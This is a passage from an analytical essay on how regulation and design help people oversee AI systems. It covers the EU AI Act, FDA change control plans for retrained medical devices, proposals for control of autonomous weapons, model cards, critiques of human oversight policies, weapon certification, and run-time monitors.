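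A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision covers systems that public authorities use. How far retraining counts as a significant design change will therefore matter a great deal to the people who work with these older systems.

### Gaps in the European rules

The Act requires developers to write down much of what the pathologists asked for, but in technical documentation intended for national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the main design choices, the assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. Providers can copy the same material into the instructions, but Article 13 doesn't list design assumptions or the optimisation objective by name.

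| What pathologists asked | What Cai's team put in the materials | What Article 13 requires in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How well does it perform, and on which cases? | Strengths and weaknesses compared with pathologists', and a rule for using them | Accuracy, what may affect it and, when appropriate, results for particular groups |
| What information does it use? | Inputs it takes and inputs it lacks | Input specifications, when appropriate |
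| Whose judgement did it learn from? | Qualifications of those who labelled the data | Relevant information about the training data, when appropriate |
| What did its makers optimise? | Not among the contents the team lists, though the team did change the objective | Intended purpose, but not the objective by name |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires a comparison with the operator's own performance, which the pathologists needed before they could use the figures.

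The articles also don't apply directly to many of the machines in the accident reports. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Patriot would fall outside it. Aircraft, cars and airport security equipment come under separate sector laws, and the Commission must consider the Act's technical requirements when it makes rules under those laws.

Machinery has now moved to the same arrangement. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, but the list of provisions it must reflect omits Article 26, which requires deployers to choose competent overseers. A sorting robot's recognition software might not count as high-risk anyway, because the amendments exclude AI used only for efficiency or quality control unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 4 may be the only provision of the Act relevant to the person at the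 end of the belt.

Under the Act, a change such as retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Planned retraining therefore doesn't count. The instructions must describe planned changes, and presumably the provider must revise the instructions to keep them correct. But the Act doesn't specifically require the provider to list the kinds of case that the old version handled well and the new one doesn't.

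### Retraining a medical device in the United States

US law has a more detailed procedure for planned retraining. The maker of a medical device usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without another application.

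The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a maker's plan for changing AI software into three parts: a description of the intended changes; the methods for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a program on images from another brand of scanner and commit to releasing the new version only if it meets a stated accuracy.

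Planned changes should generally keep the device within its intended use. A plan may include better detection of the same disease, but a maker who wants the program to look for a different disease would usually have to apply again. This distinction makes sense because a new target can change the operator's job much more than better detection of the old one.

The law allows the FDA to require labelling that users need for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under its plan for changes. The guidance recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that the maker describe, after an update, what has changed and how the device now performs. A notice sent to the hospital may still not reach the doctor.

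A maker can follow its plan exactly and still leave a doctor with an outdated rule. Like the readmission program in the earlier example, a new version could pass a test of overall accuracy while doing worse on elderly patients. A plan that set a high enough minimum accuracy for each age group would block that release.

### Knowledge as a condition of controlling a weapon

Some proposals for autonomous weapons define human control partly by what the operator knows. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use; timely human judgement and action; and accountability. On this view, a person who activates a weapon without understanding it or its surroundings doesn't have meaningful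 control of it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado didn't know how broad the system's criteria for missiles were, and they didn't have a clear enough picture of the airspace that night. A longer manual could have helped only with the first problem.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, on the duration and area of use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. A weapon that keeps learning in the field would have trouble avoiding the ban, even if its operators thoroughly understood the version they trained on.

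These are proposals, but the US defence department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, is binding internal policy. It requires training and procedures that help commanders and operators understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. It also requires further testing after a system changes, including through machine learning.

### What the documentation contains

All these rules rely on well-written documents. A common format is the model card, a short description of a trained model, its intended uses and its test results. *Responsible (use of) AI*, by Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (2023), recommends such cards to explain a model's strengths, limits and possible biases.

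In practice, developers often leave out a model's limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the least often completed. Most of these cards are written for other developers and have no legal force, so makers of medical devices may well report limitations more often. But an operator could easily take an empty limitations section to mean that the model has none.

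Public records of medical devices have had gaps too. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public FDA summaries of 130 AI devices and found that 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site. The makers may have done multi-site tests without publishing them, but a hospital couldn't have judged from the summary whether the device would work as well with its own patients and equipment.

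Cai's team found that the pathologists had accurate figures and still couldn't decide what to do with them, so complete documentation wouldn't solve the problem. The team suggests that model cards should turn detailed measures into strategies that people can act on. This takes more work than filling in a form, because the developer has to measure the users as well as the machine. The advice could also be bad if a hospital's pathologists are better or worse than those the developer measured.

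### Whether people can supervise at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that oversight rules do harm, because they make it look safe for a government to use a faulty algorithm and let it blame the overseer when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

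One reply is that many of the people in the experiments had received no explanation of where the machine failed. The experiments on teaching limits give some reason to expect better results with such an explanation, but the gains were modest and didn't appear on every task. Another reply is to accept much of Green's evidence and ask what oversight would need in order to work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role, so knowing the machine's limits is only part of what is needed.

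Green's demand for evidence seems right to me whichever reply one accepts. A regulator could add it to Article 14 by asking providers to test the system with the people who will oversee it.

 It would cost providers time and money, but it would replace an assumption about overseers with a measurement.

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, support both sides. They want people who work with AI to be taught how its abilities differ from human ones, but they doubt that training or awareness courses do much to reduce human biases, which they regard as built into the brain. If they are right, the part of Article 14 about staying aware of over-reliance may achieve little. A nurse can work out which predictions to doubt from a rule such as "it overestimates risk after surgery", but not from a warning that people trust machines too much.

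### Certifying the machine instead

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, wrote the 2019 article on lethal autonomous weapons that gave the half-second estimate of human reaction time. She argues that operator control is not a dependable safeguard because people make too many mistakes in combat and react too slowly. She would have people focus on certifying weapons before use, with rigorous tests to show that a weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

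Certification lets engineers take months over a question that a crew would have to settle in a minute. But certifiers make assumptions too. The 737 MAX was certified even though its safety assessment relied on untested beliefs about how pilots would respond to several alerts at once.

Ruling out rare errors also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon does better than Patriot's one mistake in about 20,000 flights, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake, which is more than the coalition flew in 2003. They would have to rely heavily on simulation, and a simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought to include. A retrained weapon would need new tests, since the old results apply to a different version.

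Makers can reduce how much operators need to know by confining a machine to known conditions, as the NTSB wanted carmakers to do with driver assistance. This works best when the machine can detect those conditions. A car can check from a map whether it is on a motorway, but a diagnostic program may be unable to detect that a new disease has changed its patient population.

### Machines that signal their own limits

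Lyons and colleagues recommend run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks a trained model's inputs or outputs and changes them when necessary. They also describe an automatic system on the F-16 fighter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the pilot noticing the danger. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

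The F-16 system has an unusually clear task, because it can compare the aircraft's position, attitude and speed with the terrain. Most diagnoses have no comparable check. A monitor could still look for cases unlike the diagnostic system's training data, but it would make errors too, and most of its warnings could be false if such cases were rare. The doctor would then need to understand the monitor as well as the diagnostic system.

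Midwood proposes that a system which estimates a pilot's condition should state its confidence and the circumstances that would invalidate its estimate. For example, it could report that a sensor's signal was too poor to use instead of declaring the pilot unfit. But Midwood warns that indiscriminate disclosure adds to a pilot's workload, and suggests that in combat a recommendation with a brief reason, a confidence level and the next action may be more useful than a full explanation. The paper has no data on whether this would work, but it proposes a suitable experiment, which would measure how much pilots trust the system, whether they rely on it when they should, and how well they recover after it errs.
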